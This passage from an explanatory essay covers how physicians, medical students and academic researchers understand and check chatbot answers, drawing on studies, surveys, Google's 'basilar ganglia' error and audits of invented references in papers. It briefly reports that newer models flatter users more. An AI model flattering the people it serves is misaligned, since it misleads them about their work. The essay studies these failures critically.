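For *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, Super, Bawa and Asan (2026) interviewed 15 primary care physicians about their daily practice, eight in the Netherlands and seven in the United States, between February and June 2025. Participants had to have used a language model in their practice, and a third had a significant IT role or specialist IT knowledge, so the group is probably better informed about the technology than most of their colleagues.

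These doctors used chatbots to suggest diagnoses in difficult cases, interpret laboratory results, find research and write letters to insurers. Several also used AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. One Dutch doctor had a 60-year-old patient who was plainly very ill, and he had no idea why. With her consent he described the case to a language model, which suggested a rare systemic disease. He had no knowledge of his own to check this against, so he looked the disease up in his guidebook and found that the suggestion was right.

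Another Dutch doctor now asks a language model questions that he used to send to a hospital specialist, who took days to reply. This saves time, but the specialist was the person best placed to notice a mistake.

The doctors generally knew about hallucinations. One said he was "still a little bit paranoid", because an answer can look correct without being correct. Another said that doctors must stay sharp and use their gut feeling to separate an answer that "looks right" from one that is "very weird". She was judging answers by how they look, which her colleague distrusted. Her method will catch a bizarre answer, but fabrications usually look plausible.

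The same doctor liked that an AI tool "presents all the suitable research", so she no longer had to search PubMed, the main database of medical papers. She believed the tool's results were complete, which is even harder to check than whether they are accurate, because nothing in an answer shows that an important study is missing.

Some of the other checks were better suited to the errors in question:

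- The self-described paranoid doctor used Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web and shows its sources, and grew suspicious when it cited a site he considered unreliable. This catches poor sources, though not a good source that the chatbot has misreported, as the dermatology tool built by Chanda and colleagues sometimes did.
- An American doctor reread every message that ChatGPT had polished for him, because rewording sometimes changed the meaning. He could spot this easily, since he knew what he had meant to say.
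- Dutch doctors had noticed that models lean towards American medical standards, so they asked explicitly for Dutch ones.

The Dutch doctors' observation is the most useful kind of belief about a chatbot because, unlike a general awareness of hallucinations, it lets a doctor predict when the chatbot will be wrong.

When the doctors avoided chatbots, they often had reasons other than accuracy. One trainee disliked the wordy style of chatbot messages. Others worried about putting patients' details into a public product. One American doctor thought that "ChatGPT told me to do it" would win less sympathy in court than pointing to a textbook. The lawyers Han and colleagues interviewed had similar reasons, but they kept AI away from their central judgements, whereas these doctors consulted it on diagnosis, which is central to their job.

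*Physician Perceptions of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* surveyed 52 physicians in a large hospital system in the northeastern United States between February and August 2025. About 71% used at least one AI tool, most often ChatGPT. Of these 37 users, 54% used AI for differential diagnosis (listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms) and 41% used it for documentation or administration. Many respondents worried about accuracy, legal liability, bias and lack of transparency, and nearly a third cited insufficient training as a barrier. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited whoever was available and then those people's contacts, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to help analyse the written comments.

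Many doctors give a neutral answer when researchers ask about reliability in general. *Navigating the artificial intelligence-informed patient* reports that, of 393 physicians, about 47% were neutral on whether the health information that AI tools give patients is reliable, 33% disagreed that it is, and only one person strongly agreed. A neutral answer could come from a doctor who has no opinion or from one who knows that reliability varies too much for a single answer, and the question doesn't distinguish between the two.

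The American Hospital Association's *Are AI Chatbots Ready to Aid in Clinical Decision-Making?* (2024) describes a survey in which 97% of doctors said they vetted a chatbot's output in some way. Three quarters said they used clinical decision support tools, 60% used Google and peer-reviewed studies, and nearly half asked colleagues. Doctors can use these sources to catch an invented reference or a wrong dose that they would often miss if they relied on their own knowledge. But vetting "in some way" could mean anything from reading a guideline to a quick glance.

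Doctors also have a professional reason to say that they check a chatbot's answers. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues gave 276 clinicians one of three descriptions of a physician. On a seven-point scale, the clinicians rated the physician's clinical skill at 5.93 when she used no generative AI and at 3.79 when AI was her main decision-making tool. The rating fell less when she used AI for verification. A doctor who tells an interviewer that she filters everything through her own judgement is therefore also describing herself as the kind of doctor her colleagues rate more highly.

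### Which reasoning do physicians reward?

Xu and colleagues, most of them at ShanghaiTech University, compared physicians' opinions of particular models with the models' scores on a standard test. Senior physicians wrote nine cases in specialties such as cardiology and neurology. Six language models worked through every case, as did three physicians per case: a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a doctor from another field. Each model and physician questioned a simulated patient, played by a language model, then gave a diagnosis and principles of treatment. Another 37 physicians each took at least one group of three cases, ranked the nine resulting analyses of each case from best to worst, and scored them on seven qualities.

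The physicians ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 highest overall, just ahead of the senior specialists. Junior specialists ranked in the middle, level with two of the weaker models, and doctors working outside their own specialty ranked last.

The researchers then combined the seven scores into a single measure of perceived capability and compared it with each model's result on DiagnosisArena, a test based on real clinical cases. DiagnosisArena gives credit only if the model's first diagnosis is correct. Physicians generally gave higher ratings to models that did better on the test, but at the top of the scale, further gains in accuracy brought smaller gains in ratings. This flattening is only a hint, because although a smooth curve fits the data almost perfectly, a flexible curve usually fits six points that well.

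The physicians and the test differ more clearly in which qualities raise a model's ranking. Xu and colleagues estimated how strongly each quality affected the physicians' rankings. They also took one quality at a time, shuffled its scores among the models 10,000 times, and counted how often the new ranking came close to the test's ranking. A high count suggests that the quality matters to physicians but hardly affects the test's ranking.

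| Quality | Weight in physicians' rankings | Shuffles that moved the ranking close to the test's |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical acceptability | 0.58 | 8,065 |
| Logical questioning of the patient | 0.44 | 7,143 |
| Correct diagnosis | 0.36 | 147 |
| Sound reasoning | 0.33 | 121 |
| Complete treatment | 0.26 | 3,858 |
| Complete diagnosis | 0.23 | 149 |
| Appropriate treatment | 0.18 | 530 |

An answer is clinically acceptable if a doctor could act on it in practice and it takes account of the risks. This is an overall judgement that partly depends on the other six, so its first place is unsurprising. Logical questioning came second, ahead of a correct diagnosis, although some of the 11 other physicians interviewed beforehand had said that a correct diagnosis mattered most and that good questioning could not make up for a wrong one. The gap between the two weights is within the margin of error,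 so we cannot say that questioning counted more.

Some of the physicians' comments show why they care about the process. In one case a model suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests, and a rater complained that this left the recommendation unverified. In a rare neurological case, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the right diagnosis, which most of the other models and doctors missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and the evidence it gave did not support the conclusion. Doctors have good reason to be wary of a correct answer like that, because they cannot tell it from a lucky guess.

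Orderly reasoning is a fairly good sign that a human colleague is competent, because it is hard to produce without understanding the case. A language model can also produce orderly reasoning for a wrong diagnosis, so a doctor who trusts a chatbot more when its argument is tidy may give extra trust to some of its most misleading answers.

The study could not test for this, because the interface showed the raters a reference diagnosis and treatment next to each analysis, so they did not have to detect errors themselves. That may also be why specialists and non-specialists gave similar scores, although the physicians in Kerman and colleagues' study said their trust depended on their own knowledge. Even with the reference answers, the raters agreed only moderately. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement ranged from 0.39 to 0.67 depending on the case. A doctor with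 a real patient has no reference answer, so her opinion of a model is probably a poorer guide to its accuracy than these rankings suggest.

### What medical students have learned from using ChatGPT

Medical students do not yet know enough to filter a chatbot's answers themselves. Alazzawi and Lam (2026) interviewed 15 volunteers, with an average age of 20, at two medical schools for *Uptake of Large Language Models by London Medical Students*. All of them used ChatGPT, and 13 used it in place of Google or another search engine.

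Schwartz had treated ChatGPT as a search engine too, but he did not know that it could invent sources. All 15 students had received inaccurate or outdated answers, and eight had come across invented references. One described pasting a reference into a browser and finding that it did not exist. They had learned about fabrication by catching it themselves. Unlike a news story, this gave them an example based on their own question, with the false answer and the check that exposed it.

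Nine students said they found it hard to trust ChatGPT on a subject they did not already know, and some avoided it when learning the basics of a topic. The physicians felt able to use the chatbot because they could judge its answers. The students often could not, which worried them. One student had stopped using it for answers to avoid "learning the wrong things".

The students also distinguished between tasks. All 15 used ChatGPT to summarise topics, and five practised taking a patient's history with it. Nine considered it inadequate for treatment guidelines and preferred official sources such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The distinction is sensible, since a wrong guideline could harm a patient and the correct one is easy to look up. But a summary of an unfamiliar topic is riskier than it seems, because a beginner will not notice the errors.

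Some students depended on the tool even though they knew about its errors. Eight felt they relied on it too much, and one compared the habit to an addiction. The interviewer was a medical student herself, so they may have found this easier to admit than a doctor would when talking about patients.

### Has medicine had its own *Mata*?

The nearest medical counterpart in the press coverage is a model's report of a part of the brain that doesn't exist. *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* (Corrado and Barral, 2024) introduced a family of Google models fine-tuned for medicine. The accompanying research paper included an example of a model reading a head scan and reporting an "old left basilar ganglia infarct". An infarct is an area of tissue that has died from lack of blood, but the brain has no "basilar ganglia". The basal ganglia are a group of structures deep in the brain that help to control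 movement, and the basilar artery supplies blood to the brainstem.

The Verge's *Google’s healthcare AI made up a body part* (2025) reports that Bryan Moore, a neurologist, noticed the error and told Google, which changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post without saying so. After he criticised this publicly, Google restored the original wording and added a caption saying that "basilar" was a common transcription mistake that the model had learned from its training data. The company maintained that the meaning of the report was unchanged. When The Verge published its article, the research paper still contained the error.

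Google's explanation is plausible. The model had found a real abnormality that the original radiologist had missed, and most doctors would guess the correct structure. Other specialists took the error more seriously. Maulin Shah, chief medical information officer of the hospital group Providence, called it "super dangerous" because doctors treat problems in the two areas differently.

The episode reveals more about how people check a model's output than about the model itself. Any neurologist knows that the basilar ganglia do not exist, so a doctor should catch this kind of error. Yet the paper had more than 50 authors, medical professionals reviewed it before publication, and nobody corrected the term. "Basilar" is so close to "basal" that a reader who expects "basal" can easily see that instead, so medical knowledge protects a doctor only if she reads closely.

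The same paper, *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), reported worse fabrications that attracted far less attention. A radiologist compared the model's reports on 92 head and neck scans with the originals and judged only 17% to be as good or better. In roughly half the cases where the model's report missed the correct treatment and the original did not, the model had hallucinated findings such as cysts or bleeding around the brain. An imaginary bleed is less memorable than an imaginary body part, but it could send a patient for urgent treatment.

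The "basilar ganglia" error is a much weaker public lesson than *Mata*. It occurred in a research demonstration, not in a hospital. No court or regulator punished a doctor for relying on it, and the company could describe it as a spelling mistake. The invented cases Schwartz cited became public because opposing lawyers had good reason to look them up and a judge then wrote a detailed order. A medical consultation has no opponent who checks the sources, and the notes are confidential. Similar errors in medicine could therefore go unnoticed, or be known only to the doctor who catches them.

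Transcripts made by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, have included invented passages. This is a more practical concern, because many doctors now let software write up their consultations. In principle, a doctor can easily check the note without looking anything up, because she heard what the patient said. But she has to read it soon, while she still remembers the conversation, and the main attraction of the software is that it saves her time. Shah told The Verge that after software has expanded a doctor's shorthand correctly enough times, "you stop reading".

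It is unclear how many doctors have heard of either problem. Rheumatology Republic, an Australian site for rheumatologists, retold the "basilar ganglia" story in *Made-up body parts?*, but that does not show how many doctors read it or changed how they work. The interviews with practising doctors can't settle the question either, because Kerman and colleagues and Super and colleagues had finished theirs before The Verge's article appeared. The doctors in the later study were already wary of hallucinations by then.

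## What do academics believe chatbots do?

Academics are better placed than most professionals to check a chatbot's answers, because much of what they ask about is in published papers they can open. Their beliefs about how the software works partly determine which answers they check.

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use chatbots for their own work. Eleven were PhD students and five were postdoctoral researchers, in fields from law to artificial intelligence, so the study provides little evidence about professors. Twelve rated their expertise with language models at 4 or 5 out of 5. Each participant brought a task they had already planned to do with a chatbot, such as finding papers or summarising one. They worked on it for 30 minutes over Zoom while thinking aloud, then had a short interview.

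The participants did not know beforehand that the study was about verification, so they had less reason to exaggerate how carefully they check answers than lawyers or doctors describing their habits to an interviewer. But someone who accepts an answer without thinking about it says nothing aloud, so the study mostly recorded deliberate decisions to skip a check.

Nine of the 16 said they did not trust language models, but they used them anyway because they found them useful.

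### What researchers assume when they check

Visani Scozzi and colleagues noticed misconceptions about how chatbots work, even among expert users, but did not classify them. We can infer some of them from the checks participants chose.

Some users asked the chatbot for better sources. A law student, for instance, requested "accurate and reliable resources". Such a request makes sense if the chatbot can identify which of its sources are reliable and has left them out, and it may also help if it triggers a web search. Otherwise, the model writes references that fit a stricter description. One postdoc, looking for work in a very new area, asked three times and got invented references in academic format, along with the same two partly relevant links.

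Others searched for the reference in Google Scholar or another database. An AI researcher who looked up the projects a chatbot had named described its output as random words joined together "based on some stats". Her description is crude, but it leads to a sensible check, because someone who believes it won't take a well-formatted reference as evidence that the paper exists.

Participants found several papers that existed and had titles that fitted their question, but whose contents were irrelevant. The chatbots also tended to begin by paraphrasing the question, which made the rest of the answer look relevant too. One postdoc asked for papers about storytelling. The answer's first paragraph mentioned storytelling, but the papers listed below it were about other things. He reread his prompts, suspecting that he had asked for the wrong thing, before he realised that the answer had missed the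 point from the start. He had taken the paraphrase as a sign that the chatbot understood his question, as it usually would be if a person had said it.

A data science postdoc who had already received inaccurate quotations checked one of the four in a chatbot's answer. She found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, so it was not exact, but she decided it was correct and left the other three unchecked. Checking one quotation is not enough to vouch for the rest, because a model can copy one sentence accurately and invent the next.

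When participants asked a chatbot to summarise a paper they knew, they noticed discrepancies and checked some of them. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers unchecked, partly because they thought chatbots were good at summarising, although mistakes in these summaries were harder for them to spot. By contrast, most of the London medical students Alazzawi and Lam interviewed were warier of ChatGPT on unfamiliar subjects.

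A few participants compared answers from two chatbots. Agreement is better evidence of accuracy on some questions than on others. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of a dissertation, each invented a different one, so if two chatbots name the same obscure paper, it probably exists. But if two chatbots give the same general arguments for regulating an industry, they may only have learned them from similar texts.

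Six participants put off checking information until they needed it for their own writing. This saves them from checking material they will never use. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people may never do the later check, and that a claim they first accepted as true can keep influencing their reasoning.

One participant distrusted the chatbot but believed an error in the software connected to it. He was using a version of ChatGPT connected to Consensus, a search tool for academic papers. The chatbot correctly called a paper a study, but the Consensus website labelled it a systematic review. He believed the label and discarded the paper because he did not want systematic reviews.

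### Do heavier users trust chatbots more?

An early survey found that they did. *Quantitative Insights into Large Language Model Usage and Trust in Academia* (2024) describes its respondents as 125 researchers at a private American research university, but only 88 responses were valid. Of these, 76 came from students, seven from research staff and five from faculty. The university specialised in engineering and science, and the survey ran in April and May 2024, so it is best read as a record of what technically minded students thought at the time.

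Three quarters of the 88 respondents used language models, mostly for less than five hours a week. On a five-point scale of trust, users averaged about 3 ("neutral") and non-users about 2 ("mostly distrust"). Nobody chose "completely trust". People who spent more hours with the tools tended to trust them more, though the correlation was moderate (Kendall's tau was 0.46, on a scale from −1 to 1).

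The paper suggests that using chatbots builds trust in them, and advises AI companies to promote adoption for that reason. But the survey asked each person only once, so it cannot show whether trust or use came first. People who trust chatbots may use them more, and people who get bad answers may stop. The survey also didn't test whether the heavier users were right to be more trusting, and its single score hides differences between tasks.

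In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers about how they use AI and handle references, and received 94 valid responses. Of the 86 who answered the question about use, 87% used AI tools for research. We can't read this as growth from the earlier 75%, because the two surveys sampled different people and asked different questions. The newer survey also did not measure trust. The publisher Wiley's surveys of researchers in 2024 and 2025 are better suited to tracing change.

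*GhostCite* shows what researchers do once they know that AI tools invent references. Among the 75 AI users, 41% said they met invented references often or very often, and 17% admitted citing AI-suggested papers without reading them. About 77% of all respondents called invented references a major problem or a critical crisis. Yet 80% of the 30 who answered as peer reviewers had never suspected a fake reference in a paper they were reviewing.

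These answers are compatible if researchers expect fabrications when they use chatbots themselves, but assume that their colleagues have already removed any from their manuscripts. LoDuca made a similar assumption when he signed Schwartz's brief. A reviewer who distrusts any reference from ChatGPT may still trust the same reference in a colleague's manuscript, where nothing shows that it came from a chatbot.

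### Four explanations of fabrication

*AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* examined beliefs about the software more directly. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students to describe a fabrication they had seen, how they identify fabrications, and why they think language models produce them. Fifty-two answered the last question. One researcher coded the answers and the other reviewed the coding. They agreed on about 93% of the codes for that question.

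They found four main explanations. Each contains some truth, but each also leads to mistaken expectations.

| Explanation | What it gets right | What it wrongly predicts |
|---|---|---|
| *Search engine*: the model looks in a database and invents something when it finds nothing | Obscure subjects are riskier | The model can tell when it has found nothing, and complete data would cure the problem |
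| *Pattern prediction*: the model picks likely next words | This is how the model produces text | Every answer is an equally risky guess |
| *No understanding*: the model has no grasp of what is true | Fluent text is poor evidence of knowledge | The model can never hold back an answer it is unsure of |
| *Poor prompt*: the question was vague or incomplete | A vague question forces the model to make assumptions | A careful question makes the answer safe |

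The search-engine explanation is close to the one Schwartz held. He thought ChatGPT could not invent a case, but these students knew that it invents things, so people can learn that chatbots fabricate and still believe that they look things up. Such a student would reasonably expect trouble with an obscure topic. She might also relax on a well-documented topic, where a chatbot can still get a date or an author wrong.

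Pattern prediction is the most accurate explanation of what chatbots do, but it doesn't help a user decide which answers to doubt. Someone who knows only that the model predicts words may distrust its answer about the capital of France as much as the title it gives for a minor paper. She would also need to know that chatbots are more likely to get frequently repeated facts right, and that a search tool changes which errors are likely.

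The third explanation goes too far if it leads people to expect a chatbot to always answer. Some models often abstain, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the reference test by Topaz and colleagues. The fourth explanation can lead users to blame themselves, as the postdoc did when he reread his prompts about storytelling. Better prompts help when the question was unclear, but they can't supply a fact the model never learned.

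The students' methods for spotting fabrications were weaker than some of their explanations. Just over half of their comments described judging an answer by eye, such as noticing that it was illogical or too general. Of the comments that described a real check, 30% involved going back to the same model, for instance to ask how confident it was. Repeating a question can expose a guess, since an invented detail often changes between attempts, but an answer that stays the same can still be wrong.

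The students all attended one institution and described their own habits without taking a test, so we can't assume that academics hold the four beliefs in similar proportions. It is striking that even people near the end of a computer engineering degree pictured a chatbot as a database, because academics in most other fields have had less technical training.

### Invented references in published papers

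Academia's equivalent of *Mata* is a long series of papers that cite nonexistent work. Researchers have counted these papers, so the problem is easier to measure than similar errors in medicine.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from six conferences on language technology, the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Software extracted about 742,000 references and picked out those that mentioned these conferences or the preprint server arXiv. It then compared each cited title with the titles in several databases, using the formula

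similarity = 1 − d / max(|s₁|, |s₂|)

where d is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and |s₁| and |s₂| are the lengths of the two titles. If no title in the databases scored at least 0.9, the software flagged the reference. An 80-character title could therefore contain up to eight wrong characters and still pass, which allows for typing and scanning errors.

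The researchers checked by hand 2,950 papers containing 4,104 suspicious references, stopping at the first invented reference in each paper. They counted a reference as invented if they could not find the work, or if the nearest match differed in at least two key details, such as the authors and the page numbers. They found 20 papers with invented references from 2024 and 275 from 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of all papers. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7%. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers covered only some references and gave authors the benefit of the doubt.

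In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Their software searched bibliographic databases and then the web, and flagged 2,530 references. A team of 16 people spent about a month checking these and confirmed that 739 were invalid. The invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers studied. Most were untraceable, and the rest gave a badly wrong title for a real paper.

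From 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers each year had an invalid reference. In 2025 the share rose to 1.61%, or about 235 of 14,607 papers. At the earlier average rate, the number would have been about 130. Chatbots may well explain the extra hundred or so, but some of the earlier papers came out before ChatGPT existed, so people were already citing untraceable papers without it. One incorrect title appeared in 16 papers, possibly because a website's "cite" button supplied it.

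Other fields show the same rise. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that an audit published in The Lancet found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. In computing education research, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirms only 30 invented references in 14 papers, but the number at one conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that about 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025 across four large collections of papers.

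### How conferences and publishers responded

Conferences disagreed about how severely to penalize authors for false references. Sakai and colleagues argued against automatic penalties, because an author can pick up a false reference without using AI. They found a non-existent paper listed in Google Scholar, which several researchers in the verification study used to confirm that papers exist. They recommended giving authors software to check their references before submission.

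The organisers of ACL 2026 were stricter. During final checks, software found references to non-existent work in more than 100 papers that they had already accepted. After experts confirmed the findings, the organisers rejected the papers, whether a person or a language model had written the false references. The authors had to resubmit through the normal process. ICLR, a machine learning conference, may similarly reject a reviewer's own papers if they post a very poor review with invented references.

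NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, accepted at least 53 papers in 2025 that contained an invented reference, according to an independent analysis described in *machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026). The papers had already been published, and computer scientists debated whether to retract such papers or let the authors correct them. The case for retraction is that an author who didn't check the references may not have checked the results either, but one false reference in a list of forty may have no bearing on the experiments, which favors correction.

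Journals also differ in how they handle invented references. Sabine Kleinert, an editor at The Lancet, told 林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, that her journals will reject a paper over inappropriate invented references even after the acceptance process has begun. She added that current software cannot reliably catch the most realistic ones. In *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026), Retraction Watch, a site that reports on retracted research, describes a pharmaceutical journal that still had not corrected a citation to a nonexistent Nature article. The citation named a cofounder of the site as the author. Some editors have made the mistake themselves. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) describes an editorial about academic freedom, which its publisher is investigating.

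### Why experts are among those affected

Researchers who publish at ACL conferences work on language technology, and many of them study the models that invent references. At EMNLP 2025, the research areas with higher shares of affected papers included the safety of language models and AI agents. Ignorance of how language models work probably does not explain most of these cases.

We can't tell from the audits whether technical knowledge makes a difference, because they did not record who used a chatbot, which co-author added the reference or whether it came from a contaminated database. More than 96% of the papers at EMNLP 2025 had no references confirmed as invented, and we don't know how many of their authors had used a chatbot and caught its mistakes. The audits do show that false references can get through even in a field full of experts, and some individual cases suggest how.

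Maxim Topaz, an AI researcher at Columbia University who led the Lancet audit, described his own near miss to 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. He had asked a chatbot to polish a commentary and, because he knew that chatbots fabricate, he checked every reference. A journal editor still found one that did not exist. The chatbot had added it, and Topaz had missed it through several rounds of revision. A new reference is easy to overlook when the request was to improve the wording.

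*谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes an even more clerical use of a chatbot. Academics writing a commentary for the journal PNAS had the PubMed identification numbers of the papers they wanted to cite, and used Microsoft Copilot to turn these into formatted references. They did not check the result. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases, and PNAS retracted the article in July 2026, giving the references and an AI-generated figure as reasons.

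Ordinary reference software looks up each number, and the authors seem to have expected Copilot to do the same. But the number doesn't show a paper's title or who wrote it, so a language model that doesn't look it up has to recall those details or guess. The task feels safer than asking a chatbot to find papers because the researcher has already chosen real ones, but the chatbot can still invent references.

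Both cases suggest that researchers may be more suspicious of a chatbot when they ask it for facts than when they ask it to tidy something up. In Lee and See's terms, their trust varies by function, but they misjudge how reliable the chatbot is for some functions.

Chatbots' errors may also be changing. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports that a Stanford study found the newest models almost never invent references, though Topaz and colleagues still found high rates of invented references in some 2026 models with web search off. As invented references become rarer, looking up a title will catch fewer of a chatbot's mistakes, and researchers will more often need to open the paper to see whether it supports the claim. This check takes longer, and participants in the verification study tended to postpone it.

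## Where do these beliefs come from?

Lawyers, medical students and computer engineering students have all pictured a chatbot as something that looks up its answers, so the idea probably doesn't come from any one profession's training. It is also the most common belief among the American public. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 US adults and published the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses those data and reports what people thought a chatbot does when someone asks it a question:

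| What the chatbot does | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Has a person in the background write the answer | 6% |

The correct answer is that chatbots guess the next words. Some of the 45% who said they look up an exact answer in a database may have been thinking of a chatbot with web search, which does look things up before it writes, and picked the nearest option. But someone who expects a chatbot to retrieve an exact or prewritten answer has little reason to expect an invented source. Only 51% knew that "hallucination" means making things up, while 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind and 18% that too many questions had overwhelmed it.

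Using chatbots made no visible difference. Among regular users, 44% chose the database and 27% the correct answer. Users were slightly less likely than non-users to know what hallucination means (49% against 52%), but the gap is within the poll's margin of error of 3.2 points. College graduates and white-collar workers did better on the hallucination question. The analysis doesn't report results separately for lawyers, doctors or academics, so it gives only a baseline for what they may have believed before learning anything different at work.

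### Familiar tools

The idea that a chatbot is a database probably comes from search engines, because people use both to find information. According to ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), the Pew Research Center found that searching for information was the most common use of chatbots, at 42% of users. Search engines now also show AI-written answers. For *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral ran 11,372 real queries through Google in late 2024, and 42% of those in the United States returned one. Someone who has searched Google for twenty years and always got pages that exist may not change their expectations when an AI-written paragraph appears above the links.

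Professionals have used databases for longer than most people have. In Westlaw, PubMed or Google Scholar, a full citation usually means that a record exists. Legal publishers built their AI tools into the databases lawyers already trust, and advertised the tools as nearly free of hallucinations.

The poll doesn't show where people got this belief. The best evidence that it carries over from search engines is that Schwartz and some of the physicians in Kerman and colleagues' study wrote prompts that read like search queries.

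### The comparison with people

Unlike traditional search engines, chatbots also converse, and people describe them in human terms. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a study of how people judge information, interviewees in the United States and India had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots work and resorted to words like "thinking" and "reading". Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, reports that 49% of American users think the models are smarter than they are themselves. Such language may be only a convenience, but it matters more if people also predict a chatbot's mistakes as they would a person's.

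Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether they do. Their model begins with how people judge one another. A person's chance of success at a task rises with their ability and falls with the task's difficulty. Success on a hard task is therefore strong evidence of high ability, because less able people seldom manage it, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability, because able people seldom fail it.

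The second part of the model concerns how hard people think a task is for an AI:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of *human projection*. At 1, people assume that each task is as hard for the AI as it is for humans. At 0, they judge correctly how hard each task is for the AI.

Suppose a lawyer hears that a chatbot has passed the bar exam and judges it as she would a new colleague. She thinks of colleagues as either strong or weak and, in this invented example, at first gives each a 50% chance.

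| | Strong colleague | Weak colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the bar exam | 80% | 20% |
| Supplies a real case when asked for authority | 99% | 85% |

Learning that the chatbot passed the bar exam raises the lawyer's estimate that it is "strong" from 50% to 80%. She now gives it a 96% chance of supplying a real case, up from 92%, which roughly halves her estimate of the risk of an invented one. This reasoning would be sound for a person, but a language model can do well on the exam and still get the citation wrong, because the exam mostly covers settled rules that recur in thousands of texts, while an obscure case may appear in only one.

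The same reasoning can make her too pessimistic. If the first thing she hears is that the chatbot invented a case, she lowers her estimate of the chance that it is "strong" to about 6%, and her estimate of its chance of passing the exam falls from 50% to 24%. She will then doubt its explanation of basic contract law, even though that explanation may be quite good.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether ChatGPT does worse on questions that humans find harder, using 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured a question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The 2023 version they tested, based on GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly and did about as well on the hardest questions as on the easiest.

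The 911 online participants who predicted the chatbot's performance gave it about a 90% chance of answering correctly on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. They overrated it on easy questions and underrated it on hard ones. Another 222 people predicted the performance of a randomly chosen human, and their estimates fell about twice as steeply with difficulty. People therefore seem to rely only partly on what humans find difficult when they predict a chatbot's performance, although Dreyfuss and Raux think some of the difference comes from a belief that machines are better at mathematics in general.

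Participants then saw ChatGPT get one question right or wrong and estimated the chance that it would answer another correctly. Their estimates changed as the model predicts. Based on the published regression, a success on a typical hard question raised them by about 13 percentage points more than a success on a typical easy one. A failure on an easy question lowered them by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

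Experience did not fully correct the mistake. In another experiment, participants gave each of 60 problems to either a random human or an AI and learned at once whether their choice had solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give easy problems to humans and hard ones to the AI.

Some participants met an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and typed out its answers. At the end, 34% of them chose it for everything and 55% chose the best policy. When Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI as a "black box", 15% chose it for everything and 73% chose the best policy. Each group had fewer than 60 people. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, but it did not lead more people to the best policy. The researchers suspect that many in that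 sample had misjudged which problems were hard for humans.

Trust also depends on the kind of mistake a chatbot makes. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Every answer was useless, but some were closer to what the user had asked. In their hypothetical example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, and advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. The stranger errors reduced trust by 75% more than the understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of parents who had seen strange errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of the others. However, a separate group of parents had rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful.

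An invented court case is the legal equivalent of the baby food answer, because an honest lawyer doesn't make one up by accident. A lawyer who judges a chatbot as she would a person will draw broad conclusions from the error. It is a good reason to worry about the chatbot's other citations, but much weaker evidence about its ability to shorten a letter.

Other experiments support the idea that people expect an AI that is good at one task to be good at others. Participants in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) still expected this after seeing evidence against it, and never fully learned the system's separate strengths and weaknesses. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which people were good at using a human's performance on one task to predict their performance on another, but poor at doing the same for language models. However, Dreyfuss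 and Raux cite a finding that people generalise from mathematics to physics but not to literature. Our lawyer might therefore generalise from the bar exam result to legal research but not to medicine.

None of these experiments included lawyers or doctors, and the main ones used school mathematics and an old model. Newer models may fail on different questions, but people would still have to learn which questions those are.

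### How an answer looks

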